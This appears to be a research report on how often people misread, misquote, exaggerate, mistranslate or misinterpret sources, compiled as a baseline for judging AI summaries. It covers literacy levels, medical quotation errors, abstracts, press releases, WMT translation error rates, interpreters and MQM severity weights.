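| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 or below | At most, understand short texts and find information that the question clearly points to | 26% |
| Level 2 | Find information in longer texts with some distractions, and make simple inferences from neighboring passages | About 3 in 10 |
| Level 3 | Put together meaning from larger stretches of text, and judge which information is relevant or credible | About 3 in 10 |
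| Level 4 or 5 | Work through long, dense texts with prominent distractions, and draw inferences from complex or implicit statements | 12% |

These levels describe the difficulty of the tasks a person can usually complete, not their error rate. The OECD sets each person's score at the difficulty where they would be expected to complete about two-thirds of tasks, so even someone with a solid Level 3 score would fail about a third of the tasks that match it. Some of those failures are misreadings, but others happen because people do not find the right passage, run out of patience or misunderstand the question.

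### Which figures could serve as a baseline

No published study seems to give a general rate at which adults misread ordinary prose. To measure that rate, a researcher would have to sample natural texts, ask about a representative set of the claims in them, and let people read as they normally do, none of which the sentence experiments did.

Evaluators also can't easily convert the results of these experiments into a general rate. In a collection of German text, Bader and Meng found that 4.5% of the 5,356 main clauses that named both a doer and something acted on were passive. They assume that fewer than 1% of sentences are meant to express something as implausible as a bone eating a dog. If that holds for passives too, fewer than one clause in 2,000 would be an implausible passive, so even a high error rate on such clauses would add very little to the total. But ordinary prose has difficulties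 that these experiments left out, such as long chains of pronouns, or qualifications that appear several paragraphs away from the figures they apply to. *The Principle of Least Effort and Comprehension of Spoken Sentences* also points out that people read less attentively at home than in a laboratory. The true rate for ordinary prose could therefore be well below the laboratory rates for trick sentences, but nobody knows by how much.

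The sentence experiments can provide a baseline for a narrower test of how well an AI system resolves misleading grammar. An evaluator could give the system and a group of people the same new garden-path sentences, with the same questions and the same chance to reread. The published error rates would not be a suitable baseline, because those readers had no chance to reread and the AI system may have been trained on the published sentences. The test would also reveal little about summarizing, which requires choosing what matters as well as understanding it.

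The literacy survey is most useful to a public body that wants to know what its readers would have understood from the source alone. If a long report mentions an important exception only once, many adults at Level 1 would probably not find it, and a short summary that states it plainly might serve them better. But the survey cannot give an error rate for that report, so the public body would have to measure one by testing its own readers.

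## How often people misreport sources in their work

Experiments on reading show how often people misunderstand sentences chosen to be difficult. Researchers have also compared published work with its sources to find out how many errors reach print. They have done this most often in medicine, because medical journal articles contain many claims with references that researchers can check.

### References that do not support the claim

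Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies from 14 countries, covering about 32,000 quotations. In this field, a "quotation" is any statement with a reference attached, and most are paraphrases. A quotation error means the reference does not support the statement. Researchers count misspelled names and wrong page numbers separately, as citation errors. On average, 16.9% of quotations were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

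Most of the studies divide errors into two grades. Baethge and Jergas illustrate both with cases from De Lacey and colleagues (1985), the first study of the subject.

- A **major error** seriously misrepresents the source. One article stated that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that did not mention the syndrome at all.
- A **minor error** gets a fact wrong without contradicting the writer's claim. One article referred to "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

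The average rate was 8.0% for major errors and 7.8% for minor ones. Some errors that researchers call minor would be serious in a summary. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, gives the example of a writer who reported no association between blood levels of retinol (vitamin A) and cancer, citing a study of breast cancer alone. The error counts as minor because it is a generalization, but it could badly mislead a patient with another kind of cancer.

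Many studies also count secondary quotations as errors. In these, a writer cites a review article for a finding instead of the original research. They made up 5.3% of quotations in the 18 studies that reported them. Secondary quotations credit the wrong people, but the writer may have reported the review accurately, so an evaluator interested in faithfulness should leave them out.

Seven of the 46 studies reported how well their checkers agreed, with a good average kappa of 0.73. The figure for major errors is probably more reliable than the total, though. Jergas and Baethge's earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), found only one study that measured agreement separately for major and minor errors, and its kappa for minor errors was just 0.26.

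### How far the average can be trusted

The confidence interval of 14.1% to 20.0% describes uncertainty about the average error rate across all such studies, not how much individual studies differ. Baethge and Jergas also give a 95% prediction interval of 5% to 46%, the range in which the error rate of another study of the same kind would be expected to fall.

Because the range is so wide, the average may be a poor baseline for any particular topic. Suppose an AI system writes a medical review and 10% of its quotations are wrong. That is well below the 16.9% average, but people writing on the same topic might have got only 5% wrong, or 40%.

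Some of the spread in error rates comes from the choice of journals. Mogull compares two studies of orthopedic journals that found errors in 34.2% and 17.9% of quotations. For the two journals that both studies covered, their results were close, at 22.8% and 20.0% for one journal and 15.8% and 16.2% for the other. Baethge and Jergas found only a weak tendency for journals with a higher impact factor (a measure of how often other articles cite them) to have fewer errors.

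They also found no sign that writers have become more careful since the 1980s. The estimated trend was almost exactly flat, although the confidence interval for the change in the odds of an error per decade ran from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a fifth.

### What the errors are divided by

The error rate depends on whether errors are divided by the number of references or the number of citations. If 12 citations misreport their sources in a hypothetical article that cites 50 references 78 times, the rate is 24% by references but 15% by citations. Many studies report the higher figure because they draw their sample from the reference list.

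In 2015, Jergas and Baethge calculated errors as a percentage of references and found a rate of 25.4% across 28 studies. For their 2025 review, they calculated errors as a percentage of quotations instead. Where a study had not reported the number of quotations, they assumed that authors cited each reference 1.56 times, the average in studies that reported both numbers. This method gave a rate of 17.0% for the same 28 studies. The 2025 review's headline figure is about a third lower than the 2015 figure, but nearly all of the difference comes from this change in method rather than from medical writers becoming more accurate.

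Mogull found a similar gap in 15 studies of original research articles, after removing secondary quotations where the data allowed. Those studies found 804 errors, equal to 24.1% of the number of references but 14.5% of the estimated number of quotations. About 65% of the errors were major, so roughly 9.4% of all quotations had a major error.

These lower figures depend on the assumption about how often authors cite each reference. The average error rate was 12.7% in the 22 studies where Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations, and 21.5% in the other 24. The estimated number of quotations may be too high for some of the older studies. According to Mogull, the checkers in one study judged only the first quotation of each reference, so assuming more than one quotation per reference makes that study's error rate too low. In four other studies, the checkers recorded only the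 worst error for each reference, which would miss some wrong quotations and inflate the share of major errors. The true average could therefore be nearer 20% than 17%. Baethge and Jergas also think their figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Other fields and other judges

Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations and reported an error rate of 25%. The citations came from five prestigious journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. Times Higher Education gives the breakdown:

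- 12.9% of citations were attached to statements that no outside source could possibly support. For example, some authors described their methods only by saying that they had followed another paper, and a checker could not tell whether they had.
- 8.5% did not support the statement.
- 3.6% supported the general point but not a detail.

Only the last two groups, 12.1% in total, clearly misreport a source. The first group is a fault in scientific writing, but an evaluator could not fairly compare it with the distortions and additions in an AI summary. Cumberledge, Smith and Riley later examined five leading history journals, where 24.27% of citations did not substantiate the claim, according to The College Fix's *Nearly 1 in 4 history journal citations are inaccurate*.

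All these studies rely on outside checkers, who may misunderstand the source themselves. Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, instead emailed researchers a real passage citing one of their own articles, and 2,648 replied. Of these, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate. When asked whether their article supported the statement, 62.4% said fully and 29.5% partially, while 6.5% said it was unrelated and 1.6% said it contradicted the statement. Those last two groups total 8.1%, almost the same as the rate of major errors in medicine.

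The match is encouraging but could be partly luck. Wakeling and colleagues sent nearly 128,000 invitations, and only about 2% of the researchers replied, probably because spam filters blocked many of the emails. Researchers with a grievance may have been more eager to reply, and others may have been too pleased at being cited to object.

The authors were also fairly tolerant of simplification. About 24% said the citing article oversimplified their work, but 44% of those still considered the citation appropriate. One commented, "There's obviously more nuance than their statement but it's good enough." A checker who marks every lost qualification as an error would be stricter than many of these authors.

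The error rate for a single source can be far from the average. Wakeling and colleagues cite a study by Stang and colleagues (2018) of a commentary that criticized a scale for rating the quality of medical studies. In 98% of paraphrases, other writers presented the commentary as supporting the scale. Stang and colleagues concluded that most of these writers had not read it. By contrast, Pavlovic and colleagues (2021) checked 7,438 citations of 27 well-known biomedical papers, consulted the papers' first authors about doubtful cases, and found errors in 9.2% of the citations.

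### Abstracts that disagree with their own papers

An abstract is a summary of a text by the people who know it best. Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister (1999), in *Accuracy of Data in Abstracts of Published Research Articles*, tested how well abstracts match their papers. They took 44 articles from each of six general medical journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each article, an examiner checked every piece of data in the abstract against the text, tables and figures. An abstract counted as deficient if any item differed from the article, other than by correct rounding, or did not appear there.

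Of the 264 abstracts, 104 (39%) were deficient. The rate ranged from 18% in the best journal to 68% in the worst. A second examiner checked 42 of the abstracts and agreed with the first on 38.

In 75 abstracts, at least one item differed from the article, which is a distortion. In 54, at least one item was missing from the article, which makes it an unsupported addition. Twenty-five abstracts had both faults. Pitkin and colleagues call an unsupported addition an "omission" because the article omits the item, which can cause confusion when comparing their results with other studies. They did not check whether the abstracts left out anything important, so the study gives no rate for omissions in the usual sense.

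Many of the errors were trivial. One abstract described "42 consecutive patients" when the article said that 42 of 44 had agreed to take part. Some were not trivial, such as an abstract that gave the estimated 15-year survival as 48% when the article gave it as 58%. Pitkin and colleagues do not report how many were serious. They also counted deficient abstracts rather than individual errors. If each abstract had 20 items and errors were independent, an error rate of 2.5% per item would be enough to make about 40% of abstracts deficient.

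In *How well do structured abstracts reflect the articles they summarize?*, a later and much smaller study, Peacock, Peters and Peacock found a similar rate. They compared 20 reports of randomized trials with their abstracts and found eight abstracts (40%) deficient. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 64%. Nineteen of the 20 abstracts correctly stated the trial's primary outcome, the result it was mainly designed to measure. This suggests that writers are more careful with the main point than with the details, a difference that an error rate treating all details alike would not show.

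### Exaggeration in press releases and the news

A university press release also restates a paper, but for readers who will probably never see the original. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration:

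- **Advice** that was more direct or explicit than anything in the paper.
- **Causal claims** that were stronger than the paper's, when the research had found only a correlation. For example, a paper might report that stressed people drink more wine, and a news story might say that wine causes stress.
- **Claims about people** drawn from research on animals, cells or computer simulations, when the paper itself had not drawn them.

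In a replication study of the same title, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to releases from the same universities in 2014 and 2015. Two researchers coded every item, whereas Sumner and colleagues had double-coded about a quarter. Each cell in the table gives the 2011 result first, then the 2014–15 result.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated, if the release did | News stories that exaggerated, if the release did not |
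| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | 40% / 51% | 58% / 49% | 17% / 60% |
| Causal claims | 33% / 27% | 81% / 82% | 18% / 16% |
| Claims about people | 36% / 21% | 86% / 72% | 10% / 9% |

The rates for press releases cover only releases where that type of exaggeration was possible. For example, the row for causal claims excludes releases about clinical trials.

The results for causal claims held up best. Bratton and colleagues also cite a Dutch replication that found the same link between exaggeration in press releases and in the news, and a German study in which 45% of news headlines made a stronger causal claim than the paper. The drop in claims about people may be due to an agreement to be open about animal research, which most of the universities had signed by then. Before that, some press officers had avoided mentioning animals to keep the laboratories' locations secret.

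The link for advice disappeared in the replication, and Bratton and colleagues suspect that the way they defined exaggerated advice is the reason. If a paper associates chocolate with a lower risk of disease, a responsible press officer might add that people should not eat too much of it. The coding rules count this advice as exaggeration because it is not in the paper, even though many readers would be better off with it.

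The definition of a causal exaggeration was also strict. Researchers placed each claim on a seven-step scale, so changing "is associated with" to "is linked to" counted as a step up. Adams and colleagues (2017) found that readers do not consistently distinguish between some of these steps. When the team stopped counting moves between those steps, exaggeration rates fell, but news stories still tended to follow their press releases.

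An evaluator has to decide which text is the source, because a journalist who repeats an exaggerated press release has reported the release faithfully but not the paper. The last column of the table is a better guide to how often journalists add exaggeration themselves, which is 16–18% for causal claims.

Unlike quotation errors, causal overstatements in press releases seem to become less common once people draw attention to them. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report that these overstatements decreased after the 2014 study came out. An old human baseline can therefore be out of date even if the task has not changed.

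### News stories checked by the people in them

Since 1936, researchers in the United States have measured newspaper errors by sending stories to people named in them and asking what was wrong. In the largest of these studies, *Accuracy Matters* (2005), Scott Maier sent out 4,800 stories from 14 newspapers and received 3,287 replies. Respondents found at least one factual error, such as a wrong name, number or quotation, in 48% of the stories. The share rises to 61% when subjective errors such as sensationalism or missing information are included, according to a blog post by Stray that reproduces Maier's summary of the research. The seven earlier studies in that summary found rates between 41% and 60%.

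*News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) repeated the exercise with ten regional newspapers. People found factual errors in 60% of the Swiss stories and 52% of the Italian ones, but the Italian figure is not very reliable because only 15% of the Italians replied. The most common factual errors in both the Swiss and the American stories were misquotations and wrong headlines. The most common complaint overall was missing essential information, reported for 35% of the Swiss stories and 28% of the American ones.

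The people affected did not consider most of the errors serious. On a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), the Americans rated factual errors 2.8 on average and the Swiss rated them 2.5. Porlezza and colleagues also describe an Irish study in which only 3.4% of 134 respondents rated the errors they found as serious or very serious. But when the Irish researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves, they found errors in 29, so the high error rates are not simply due to oversensitive interviewees.

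Maier also found that newspapers rarely correct their errors, so printed corrections would make a poor baseline. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, he describes following up 1,220 stories in which people had found factual errors. The newspapers had published corrections for 23 of them, so a count based on corrections would have missed 98% of the faulty stories. Complaining hardly helped, as 130 people said they had told the newspaper about an error and only four corrections resulted.

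Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) misreported Maier's own results. It said that 61% of the stories contained "factual inaccuracies", but that figure also counts subjective errors. The rate for factual errors was 48%.

### Which of these tasks resemble summarizing

The table brings together the main results. A dash means that the researchers did not report a rate for serious errors.

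| Task | Unit of count | Total error rate | Serious-error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citing sources in medical writing (Baethge and Jergas) | Quotation | 16.9% | 8.0% |
| The same, original research articles only (Mogull) | Quotation | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| Citing sources in general science journals (Smith and Cumberledge) | Citation | 25%, or 12.1% without statements that no source could support | 8.5% |
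| Citing sources in any field, judged by the cited author (Wakeling and colleagues) | Citation | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| Writing the abstract of one's own paper (Pitkin and colleagues) | Abstract | 39% | – |
| Writing a press release about a correlational study (Sumner and colleagues; Bratton and colleagues) | Press release, causal claims only | 33%; 27% | – |
| Writing a news story from a press release that did not exaggerate (the same two studies) | News story, causal claims only | 18%; 16% | – |
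| Reporting local news (Maier) | News story | 48% factual, 61% of any kind | – |

Writing an abstract is the closest task to summarizing a supplied text, since the writer has the whole article and has to shorten it. But authors also know things about their study that aren't in the article, so some claims that appear only in the abstract are probably true. Authors may also revise the article and forget to update the abstract. Someone summarizing another person's paper would have neither problem but might understand the paper less well.

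Press releases and the news stories based on them are nearly as close a comparison. Their writers restate a text for a general audience, which many people also use AI to do. But the measured error rates cover only a few kinds of distortion and addition, so the total error rate must be higher. Universities also have a motive to make their research sound important, which someone hired to write neutral summaries would not have.

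Citing a source is a different task from summarizing one. The writer starts with a point to make, looks for support and takes one claim from each source, sometimes without reading it. One researcher who replied to Wakeling and colleagues thought a paper had cited theirs only because their title contained the word "transporter". Someone summarizing a text in front of them can hardly make that kind of error. Quotation studies also have no category for leaving out a source's main findings, because a citing writer doesn't have to include them.

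The citation rates are better suited to judging AI systems that write reports or answers with references, but the units still have to match. The EBU and BBC's 15% is the share of answers that misrepresented a broadcaster's content, and one answer can contain several claims from the same source, so it can't be compared directly with the 8.0% of medical quotations that had a major error.

Local news reporting resembles summarizing least. Reporters work from interviews and events as well as documents, so there is often no written source to check the story against. The people who judged the stories compared them with their own memory and their own view of what mattered. Porlezza and colleagues note that reporters often disagree with these judges about what counts as an error.

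All of these figures come from writing published in 2022 or earlier. They are hard to replace because an evaluator who samples journal articles or press releases from 2026 cannot assume that people wrote them unaided. Baethge and Jergas suggest that their estimate may be among the last largely unaffected by AI.

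## How often professional translators and interpreters make errors

Translation gives unusually good evidence about human error because researchers regularly have the same checkers mark human and machine translations of the same texts. Each year, the organizers of WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, collect recent texts. Research teams and companies submit machine translations, and professional agencies translate the texts too. The agencies' versions, called reference translations, serve partly as a standard for automatic scoring. In many campaigns, the checkers also mark them as if they came from another system, which makes them close to a matched baseline.

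Some campaigns use MQM (Lommel and colleagues, 2014), in which checkers record the location, type and severity of each error. Most WMT campaigns that use MQM have followed the list of error types in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), a large-scale study of how people evaluate machine translation. Since 2024, WMT has mainly used a simpler method called Error Span Annotation (ESA). ESA checkers mark errors without naming their type, then score the translation from 0 to 100 (*Beyond Prompts*, 2026).

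### Errors in reference translations

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, compiled the MQM results for 11 human translations from the 2022 to 2024 campaigns. A segment is the text a checker marks at one time, which can be a single line or a whole paragraph. In the table, A and B are versions of the same text translated by two different agencies.

| Human translation | Segments with an error | Errors per segment | Rank among all translations |
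| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 English–German, A | 30.3% | 0.44 | 1st of 16 |
| 2022 English–German, B | 35.6% | 0.56 | 3rd of 16 |
| 2022 English–Russian | 40.5% | 0.66 | 1st of 16 |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 86.2% | 0.90 | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 English–German | 58.9% | 1.80 | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 Hebrew–English | 30.2% | 0.46 | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 86.7% | 2.77 | 12th of 16 |
| 2024 English–German, A | 47.6% | 1.25 | 9th of 19 |
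| 2024 English–German, B | 41.9% | 1.18 | 6th of 19 |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 18.6% | 0.33 | 8th of 15 |
| 2024 Japanese–Chinese | 31.8% | 0.58 | 2nd of 15 |

The share of segments with at least one error ranges from 18.6% to 86.7%. The median is 40.5% when calculated from Kim and colleagues' figures, although they report 31.8%. A human translation ranked first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three pairs in 2024.

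### Accuracy and style

Many of these errors are typos, awkward phrasing or poor style, which MQM checkers also mark, so a segment with an error may still be faithful to its source.

Kim and colleagues counted several types of error so they could imitate them in a test of scoring software. The table shows the four types that the checkers themselves had labeled.

| Type of error in human translations | Errors per 1,000 segments | Share that were major |
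| --- | --- | --- |
| Typos and similar slips | 142.9 | 1.1% |
| Wrong names | 24.1 | 44.0% |
| Added content | 21.7 | 51.5% |
| Words left in the source language | 20.2 | 25.3% |

The frequencies are medians across language pairs. The row for names covers only three pairs, because the other campaigns counted wrong names as mistranslations. In those three, wrong names made up from 2.6% (English–Russian) to 14.7% (Hebrew–English) of the human translators' errors.

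The row for added content is the most useful for judging summaries because it approximates how often humans add unsupported content. Professional translators added content about once in every 46 segments, and checkers considered about half of these additions major.

The error types that Kim and colleagues set out to imitate covered a median of only 38% of the errors in human translations. Style and fluency problems made up the largest share of the rest and were almost never major. Other mistranslations were less common but often major. They also used a software rule to look for reversed negations, which matter a great deal in a summary, but they did not validate the rule and do not rely on its results. They give no separate figure for omissions.

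They also do not report how many segments had an accuracy error of any kind, so the 40.5% cannot be used as a rate of unfaithfulness. WMT publishes its checkers' marks, so an evaluator could calculate that rate from the MQM campaigns.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how often major errors occurred. In the scoring system that Kim and colleagues used, a major error adds five penalty points and most minor errors add one. The Spanish translation averaged 0.33 errors and 0.55 points per segment. If every minor error added exactly one point, the 0.22 points in excess of the error count must come from major errors, each of which adds four more points than a minor one. That gives about one major error in 18 segments. The same calculation gives one in 20 for the better German translation of 2022 and one in two for the Chinese–English translation of 2023. The true rates are probably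 somewhat higher, because minor punctuation errors add only a tenth of a point.

### Why the rates differ so much

**The number of checkers** probably explains much of the 86.2% for English–Chinese. Three people marked each segment in that campaign, compared with one in the others. A segment probably counted as faulty if any of the three marked an error, since it's otherwise hard to see how 86% of segments could contain one when the translation averaged only 0.90 errors per segment. If the three had worked independently, each would have needed to find errors in only about 48% of segments to produce the 86%, or somewhat more if they tended to mark the same segments. Alon Lavie, who helps organize WMT's evaluation research, told Slator, a trade publication, that even human evaluators miss different subsets of errors, so adding checkers will usually raise the count.

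**Strictness and difficulty** are harder to separate. The two human translations with errors in more than 86% of segments came from the campaigns in which checkers also found the most errors in machine translations. Kim and colleagues therefore think the spread reflects marking practice as much as translation quality. But the Chinese–English translation ranked 12th of 16 with the same checkers, so it seems to have been poor as well as strictly marked.

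**The translator** made a modest difference in the two campaigns that allow a direct comparison. When two agencies translated the same English texts into German, their shares of faulty segments differed by about five percentage points in 2022 and six in 2024. Some agencies do much worse, though. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 checked the human translations before the main evaluation and gave the Russian and Hindi ones the lowest scores. The Russian agency improved its work after seeing the scores, but the Hindi agency replied that its translation was flawless. Human checkers later ranked the Hindi translation in the third group.

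Measured error rates also differ by **language pair**. In 2024 the German and Spanish agencies translated the same English test set, but checkers found errors in more than twice as many German segments as Spanish ones. The best machine translations into Spanish were also nearly flawless. Spanish may be easier to translate into, but the Spanish campaign also used a different list of error types, and its checkers may have been more lenient.

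**Longer segments** have more chances to contain an error, as longer summaries do. Since 2024, WMT has kept paragraphs whole instead of splitting them into sentences, and in 2025 it aimed for about 100 words per segment. Its percentages are therefore not directly comparable to an AI summary's error rate per sentence.

### How human translations now compare with machine ones

The 2024 rankings make human translators look further behind than they were. The best machine translations beat the human ones by 0.13 to 0.43 penalty points per segment, which is less than half of one minor error. Kim and colleagues do not test whether these gaps could be due to chance. When WMT had the 2024 translations scored by the ESA method instead, the human versions reached the top group in seven of 11 language pairs, including German and Spanish, where the same human translations had ranked between sixth and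 ninth under MQM.

In 2025, human translations reached the top group in six of the 15 pairs that had one, according to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 14 of 16. The results differed greatly by language:

- The human translation into Icelandic scored 87.5 and the best machine translation 77.6.
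- Into Chinese, the human translation scored 82.1. Ten machine translations scored higher, the best of them 88.4.
- Into Maasai, a language of East Africa with little training data, the human translation scored 9.6 out of 100 and the best machine translation 9.8.

The Maasai score is so low that the translation, the marking or both must have been faulty. Hiring a professional therefore does not guarantee a usable baseline.

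The comparison was also slightly uneven. The organizers picked many of the texts because software predicted that machine translation systems would find them hard, which probably favored the human translators. The agencies that translated Czech videos first watched them to correct the automatic transcripts, while the systems received the videos with uncorrected transcripts. On the other hand, Kocmi and colleagues point out that agencies do not necessarily revise WMT translations as thoroughly as sworn or published ones. The human scores therefore reflect ordinary professional practice rather than the best translators can do.

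Error counts also don't measure good writing. In a separate analysis of 40 documents translated into Serbian, a researcher marked both errors and passages that were exceptionally natural while keeping the full meaning. Such passages made up about 4% of the words in the human translation, slightly more than in Gemini's. But Gemini made fewer errors, and of the 15 translations with no errors, it produced seven and the human translator produced three.

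*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo et al., 2026) analyzes the ESA marks that WMT released for the 2026 campaign. It distinguishes between translations that people wrote from scratch and those they made by correcting machine output (post-editing).

| Translation | Errors per segment | Major errors per segment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human, from scratch | 1.22 | 0.30 |
| Human, post-edited | 0.81 | 0.36 |
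| AI translations assembled by Kanojia and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.55 |

Post-editing left fewer errors overall but slightly more major ones. Editors may have tidied the wording and missed some mistakes in meaning, but nobody can check this because the released data doesn't include error types. The rows also cover somewhat different segments.

Human translation from scratch had the highest average score of all 44 entries. But people translated only six of the 16 language pairs that Kanojia and colleagues studied, so their average may be skewed by easier or harder texts, or by stricter or more lenient checkers. On identical segments, which allow a safer comparison, both kinds of human translation scored almost six points higher than the AI translations that Kanojia and colleagues had assembled. Across all 16 pairs, the six strongest AI entries also averaged about six points higher than those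 AI translations. The best AI systems and the professionals therefore seem roughly level, though this comparison is indirect and the balance may differ by language.

The ranking of post-edited translations again depended on the unit of count. They came eighth when Kanojia and colleagues averaged over segments and second when they averaged over documents. The type of checker affected the ranking even more. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an AI checker that ranked post-edited translations first or second in every language pair but put translations from scratch in the middle of the table. One possible reason is that AI checkers give higher scores to translations that stay close to the structure of the source and penalize the freer choices people make. If so, an evaluator who relies on an AI checker could make human writers look less faithful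 than they are.

When the best translations are this close, the errors still marked in them may not mean much. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) consider most of the errors marked in a typical example from the 2026 campaign to be subjective preferences. They collected 3,456 harder items for their Last Translation Benchmark, such as "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a feminine Czech word for the nurses, although the sentence implies that they are men. The human translator got it right. Such items show that AI systems still make errors that a careful person avoids, but not how often, because the benchmark accepted only items that at least eight of ten machine translations got wrong and a person got right.

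Future campaigns may provide less evidence about unaided translators. In its plans for the latest campaign, WMT (2026) encouraged post-editing for the human references and said many language pairs would have no human reference.

### Interpreters, who cannot revise

Interpreting shows what kinds of errors people make when they have no time to revise, because interpreters have to speak within moments of hearing the original and can't reread the source or correct a draft as translators can.

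The best-known evidence comes from Flores and colleagues, who recorded consultations with Spanish-speaking families in American children's hospitals and clinics and searched the transcripts for errors. In the first study (2003), of 13 consultations, 63% of the errors had possible clinical consequences, according to *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients*, a systematic review. One interpreter left out questions about drug allergies. Another told a mother to put amoxicillin, an antibiotic that children normally swallow, into her child's ears. In a third error, an instruction to put cream on a facial rash became an instruction to put it on the whole body.

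The second study (2012) compared professional interpreters with untrained ones, such as relatives or hospital staff, and with consultations that had no interpreter. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a review of research on the subject, gives these results:

| Interpreter | Consultations | Errors with possible clinical consequences | Errors that were omissions | Errors that were "false fluency" |
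| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional | 20 | 12% | 41.9% | 13.6% |
| Untrained | 27 | 22% | 46.3% | 31.6% |
| None | 10 | 20% | 54.2% | 35.9% |

False fluency means using a word that is wrong or does not exist in the other language. By this measure, using an untrained interpreter was no safer than using none. Training seems to matter a lot even among professionals.2% of the errors made by those with more than 100 hours of training had possible consequences, compared with 12% for those with less.

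The percentages in the table are shares of errors, so they do not show how many errors each group made per consultation. If untrained interpreters also made more errors in total, the difference in risk to patients would be larger than the gap between 12% and 22% suggests.

It is also unclear why the share of errors with possible consequences was so much higher in 2003 than in 2012. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, a study of an emergency department, found that about half of the errors by untrained interpreters were important. Its authors suggest that Flores's two studies differed because they included different kinds of untrained interpreters. That can explain only part of the difference, because the 63% found in 2003 also includes errors by hospital interpreters. The people judging the transcripts in 2003 may have been quicker to label an error as possibly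 consequential, and the sample of 13 consultations could easily have been unusual.

### What carries over to summarizing

WMT's basic design would work just as well for summaries, but its error rates are harder to transfer. Its rates for additions, wrong names and changed meanings are a better guide to human summarizing than its totals, because those errors occur in both tasks, while the totals include many style errors. But some mistranslations happen because the translator misjudges a foreign word or idiom, which isn't a risk for a person summarizing a text in their own language. Summarizing has other risks, because the writer has to condense the text and join facts from different passages. For example, a summarizer has more chances to attach a figure to the wrong date than a translator who works through the text in order.

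Omission counts are the hardest to apply to summaries, because a translator or interpreter has to convey everything, even minor remarks, while someone writing a summary is supposed to leave most of the text out. Omissions made up between 42% and 54% of the errors in Flores's second study. Many of them might be acceptable in a summary of the same consultation, though leaving out the question about drug allergies would not be. To use this kind of data for summaries, an evaluator would have to recheck each omission against the transcripts and judge whether the reader needed the missing information.

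Interpreting is most relevant to summaries that people write under similar pressure, such as minutes taken during a meeting or notes typed while a patient is talking. But an AI system that works from a recording can go over it more than once, so the evaluator has to decide whether to let the people in the comparison do the same.

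## Grading how serious an error is

With severity weights, misspelling a name counts for less than reversing the result of a vote. Translators have used them since at least the 1990s, and usually add up the points for all the errors in a text. Medical researchers often grade errors by the harm they could do to a patient, while some of the best-known AI summary benchmarks mainly sort errors by type.

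### The official MQM weights and the WMT version

In *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024) present the current version of MQM on behalf of the council that maintains it. By default it has four severity levels:

- **Neutral (0 points):** a change the checker would merely prefer, or an error that is not the translator's fault.
- **Minor (1 point):** an error with a limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is.
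- **Major (5 points):** an error that seriously affects any of these, for example because the meaning changes significantly or because the error is in a prominent place.
- **Critical (25 points):** an error that makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or that risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

Evaluators can also give some types of error extra weight. Lommel and colleagues suggest weighting accuracy more heavily in legal texts and style more heavily in marketing. *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), part of an online MQM tutorial, gives an example. Ten minor errors of ordinary types add 10 points. Two major errors, normally 5 points each, add 20 because their type has double weight, so the total is 30.

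All these numbers are defaults. According to *Experts, Errors, and Context*, users may change everything in the MQM standard except its vocabulary and file format. *Preliminary Stage*, another part of the tutorial, notes that an error can be critical in one project and minor in another, so each project needs its own settings.

The WMT campaigns keep 5 points for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones (0.1 for minor punctuation), but they reserve the 25 points for "non-translation", a passage so garbled or unrelated to the source that a checker cannot pick out separate errors. A fluent sentence with the wrong dose of a medicine would count as an ordinary major error and add 5 points, the same as five awkward phrases. Under the official weights it would probably add 25. WMT's version works for ranking translation systems, but an evaluator who used it for medical summaries could not distinguish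 the most dangerous errors from other major ones.

### Other professional schemes

An association of automotive engineers wrote **SAE J2450**, a standard for translated car repair information. Checkers sort errors into seven types and label each one serious or minor, and the points depend on both type and severity. *J2450*, a guide by the translation company EC Innovations, gives 5 points for a serious wrong term and 2 for a minor one. Syntax errors, omissions and additions get 4 points if serious and 2 if minor. Checkers divide the total by the number of words in the source.

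SAE International warns in *J2450_201608 Translation Quality Metric* (2016) that the standard is unsuitable for owner's manuals and marketing because it leaves out style. Many companies used it for other work anyway, as Lommel, Burchardt and Uszkoreit (2013) describe in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics*.

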